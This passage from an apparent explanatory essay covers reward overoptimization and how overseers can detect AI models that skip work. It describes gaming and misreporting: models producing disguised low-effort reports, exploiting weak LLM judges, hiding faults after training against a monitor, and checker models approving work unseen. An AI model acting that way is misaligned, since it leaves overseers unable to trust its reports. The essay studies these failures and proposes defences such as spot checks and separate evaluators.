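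Disguised reports become more common in this example only because they pass the check slightly more often. Nobody asked for disguise, and the model needs no intent to deceive. Spot checks can reverse the trend. If the developer checks the work behind 7% of the reports and rejects any where it was skipped, disguised reports pass 88% of the time, less often than careful ones, and their share shrinks with each round.

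Researchers call the general problem reward overoptimization. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to get high scores from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this second step goes too far. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then optimized answers to score well on the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

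The simplest method they tested generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in the gold score followed the formula:

gain = d × (α − β·d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The constant α measures how much selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

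Some of the lost benefit is ordinary noise. Suppose a report's score is the sum of the work it contains and an unrelated amount of polish, both normally distributed. When a developer selects for higher scores, the share of the increase that comes from work is:

variance of work / (variance of work + variance of polish)

If polish has nine times the variance of work across a model's drafts, only a tenth of an increase in score reflects more work. But this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute, such as less well-behaved noise or a different failure of the reward model.

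*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example small enough to calculate exactly to show that the effect of optimizing a flawed score depends on which outputs the score overrates. When the score overrated outputs that were initially rare, optimization raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The true reward fell from the start when the score overrated an output that was already common. Low-effort reports may be closer to the second case, because a model can easily produce a generic review without any training.

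Training can make a model look more diligent while doing less. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. After training, the average response was 80% longer and contained about ten times as many citations and legal terms. Overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because only 11% of responses gave an answer in the required form, down from 90%.

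The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the answer at the end may have been cut off, since responses had a limit of 256 tokens and the reward favoured filling all of them. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without a longer limit. Either way, a check that counted citations would have rated the trained model as more diligent. Every case name the researchers extracted after training looked plausible, so an overseer would have had to look up the cases rather than just check the form of the citations.

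### Peer-prediction scores as rewards

Shared-information scores should be safer rewards than style scores, because rewording can't raise the true mutual information between two reports. Qiu and colleagues used them to repair an 8-billion-parameter model whose accuracy they had lowered by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. A model with only 135 million parameters scored answers by how well they helped predict other models' answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter LLM instead of these scores worked less well.

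Qiu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that peer prediction withstands optimization. But they prepared the scored pairs before training, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones scored higher than they deserved. The result shows that the scores contain useful information about accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a model spent thousands of steps searching for higher scores.

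*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a similar score to adjust the size of training updates. Three small models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's conclusion. The score measures how much a model's answer helps it predict that conclusion. Answers with high scores receive smaller updates. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three collections of problems, and the gains levelled off over five rounds of training.

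This method doesn't maximize the score, so it can't show whether the score would remain reliable as a reward. Why the updates help is also unclear. Feng and colleagues describe a procedure in which each model trains on its own answer, and trains harder when that answer was a poor guide to the group's conclusion. The models also take turns writing the conclusion and train fully on it, which may account for some of the improvement. Ordinary self-training and majority voting didn't produce the same gains.

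Rewarding agreement alone would be worse, because models could all give the same answer regardless of the question. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that avoids this. Two models judge each answer in a set as correct or incorrect, and a two-by-two table counts how often each pair of verdicts occurs. The table's determinant is the product of the two counts on the diagonal minus the product of the other two. The score is based on the product of the determinants for two separate sets of answers.

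If both models always approve, the determinant is zero and they earn nothing. If they approve together four times, reject together four times and disagree once in each direction, the determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. But two models that copy the same unreliable source can approve together five times and reject together five times, which gives 25. The score therefore doesn't reward models for approving everything, but it can still reward them for using the same shortcut. The proof that truthful reporting is best doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how a model reports its judgment, and copying changes the judgment itself.

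The same problem occurs among people. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of peer grading with an equilibrium in which everyone takes the same low-effort shortcut. They propose turning peer-prediction scores into payments. In the earlier example with two reviewers, a careful reviewer scored 0.32 on average and one who skimmed scored 0.16. If a reviewer values the effort saved by skimming at 10, a journal would have to pay more than 62.5 per point to make careful reading worthwhile. Such payments reward effort without requiring the journal to accuse anyone, but everyone taking the same shortcut would still be an equilibrium.

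Training on such scores could also encourage a model to add details that other reports are likely to mention, even if useless to the reader. Robertson and Koyejo warn that the protection against gaming can fail in this case. Xu and colleagues didn't test their statement-level score as a training reward.

### How far the comparison with text detectors goes

Most of the evidence on evasion comes from people who wanted to get past a detector, or from researchers imitating them. A model that skips part of a task may not be trying to do that. If nobody has trained or selected it to pass a particular check, there is little reason to expect its low-effort output to be well disguised. Detection rates for unaltered text would then be a better guide than rates after adaptive rewriting.

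A model's developer also has powers that an editor lacks. The developer chooses the training data, can record every file the model opens, and can change the model after finding a fault. The developer can rerun a task with one detail changed, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first version and become suspicious. Suppose a model's review includes the complaint that a study had only 40 participants. The developer changes the number to 4,000 throughout the paper and generates a new review. If the complaint remains, the model probably didn't base it on the paper.

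These powers don't remove the problem once the check influences training. A reward that favoured the appearance of diligence was enough to produce the legal model's behaviour, without any wish to deceive. Other research has found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide a fault instead of removing it. Experiments that trained rewriters against text detectors are closer to this situation than those that used a single paraphrase. The match is imperfect because those rewriters received a direct reward for evasion, whereas a model in ordinary training also gets rewards for doing the task well.

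Spot checks also deter people and models differently. A reviewer who knows that the editor checks 7% of reports may work carefully on all of their own, even if the editor never checks one. A model might respond similarly to a stated rule, but ordinary training changes it only through the rewards it receives. The developer may therefore detect shirking through spot checks without reducing it, unless the results affect the model's training or use. A model can adapt to checks that affect its training, so those checks have to test the work itself.

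### Keeping a check useful

The simplest protection is to keep a check out of training and use it only to measure the result. The developer then gives up whatever the model could have learned from the check, which may be considerable, since Gao and colleagues found that moderate optimization helped. Using the check to choose which version of a model to release weakens this separation. Releasing the best-scoring of ten versions is the same kind of selection as keeping the best of ten answers. By the formula for d², it amounts to about 1.4 units of KL divergence, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. This pressure is mild, but it adds up if the developer keeps choosing versions with the same check.

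A separate check can show that the training score no longer reflects quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write medical and scientific answers. An LLM judge rewarded each answer by a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular treatment. Three stronger judges not used in training then graded the same answers by the same criteria.

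A model trained with a weak judge increasingly learned to satisfy only that judge. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous measurement. In medicine, all three outside judges rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

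The weak judge made many errors that an editor would recognize, such as giving credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, left a required claim unstated, or merely addressed the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors about a seventh as often. On the model's answers from before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The 65% covers only new credits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why an error rate measured before training can be misleading.

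A second detector also has to measure something different from the first, because one with the same standard for good work may approve the same bad reports. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete by the list's standards but less accurate, concise and relevant.

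*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests whether developers can predict, before training, which known flaws of an LLM judge a model will learn to exploit, so that they can reject a vulnerable judge. This can help only with flaws that someone has already found.

Updating a check during training delays overoptimization against it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), fresh expert scores realigned a reward model with the expert, but the language model overoptimized against each updated version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

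Verified samples can make the score itself more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality can improve when a reward model learns from M comparisons between answers. If K is the KL divergence that training allows, σ the spread of true quality, and p the share of known answers relevant to a given task, then:

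gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ from a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ from a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. Optimizing much beyond K = log(pM) can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the score, so the formula also suggests when to stop. The proof uses a simplified model of answers, but the predicted pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues studied preferences between answers, so an overseer who wants to measure effort would need comparisons by someone who had checked the work.

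The checker may also shirk. Suppose one AI model checks another's work and receives a reward of 1 for approving correct work, a penalty of λ for approving faulty work, and 0 for withholding approval. If the work is correct with probability p, approving it without looking has a positive expected reward whenever p > λ × (1 − p). At p = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 9 to prevent this, and at p = 0.99 it has to exceed 99. *PROVE* (2026) finds the same pattern in a more complex setting, where the penalty had to exceed about 11 and grew without limit as the other model became more reliable. It proposes rewarding the checker for verified evidence instead of for the outcome. An editor could similarly ask a spot checker to identify the passage that supports a reviewer's criticism.

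An overseer with many reports from one model can detect shirking far more reliably than an editor with a single report. At a 1% false-positive rate, GEM-S would miss nearly all individual reviews written from the abstract alone. But if a model always works that way and the overseer averages its scores over 50 papers, the detection rate rises to about 95%. This assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the overseer knows the average for honest reviews. It also assumes that the test still scores abstract-only reviews lower than honest ones, which GEM failed to do on papers from 2026.

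If a model skips the work on a tenth of its papers, 44 random spot checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. But if it skips the work only on very long papers, which make up 5% of the total, and on just half of those, 44 checks have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. An overseer who suspects this should check very long papers separately, where seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding a case.
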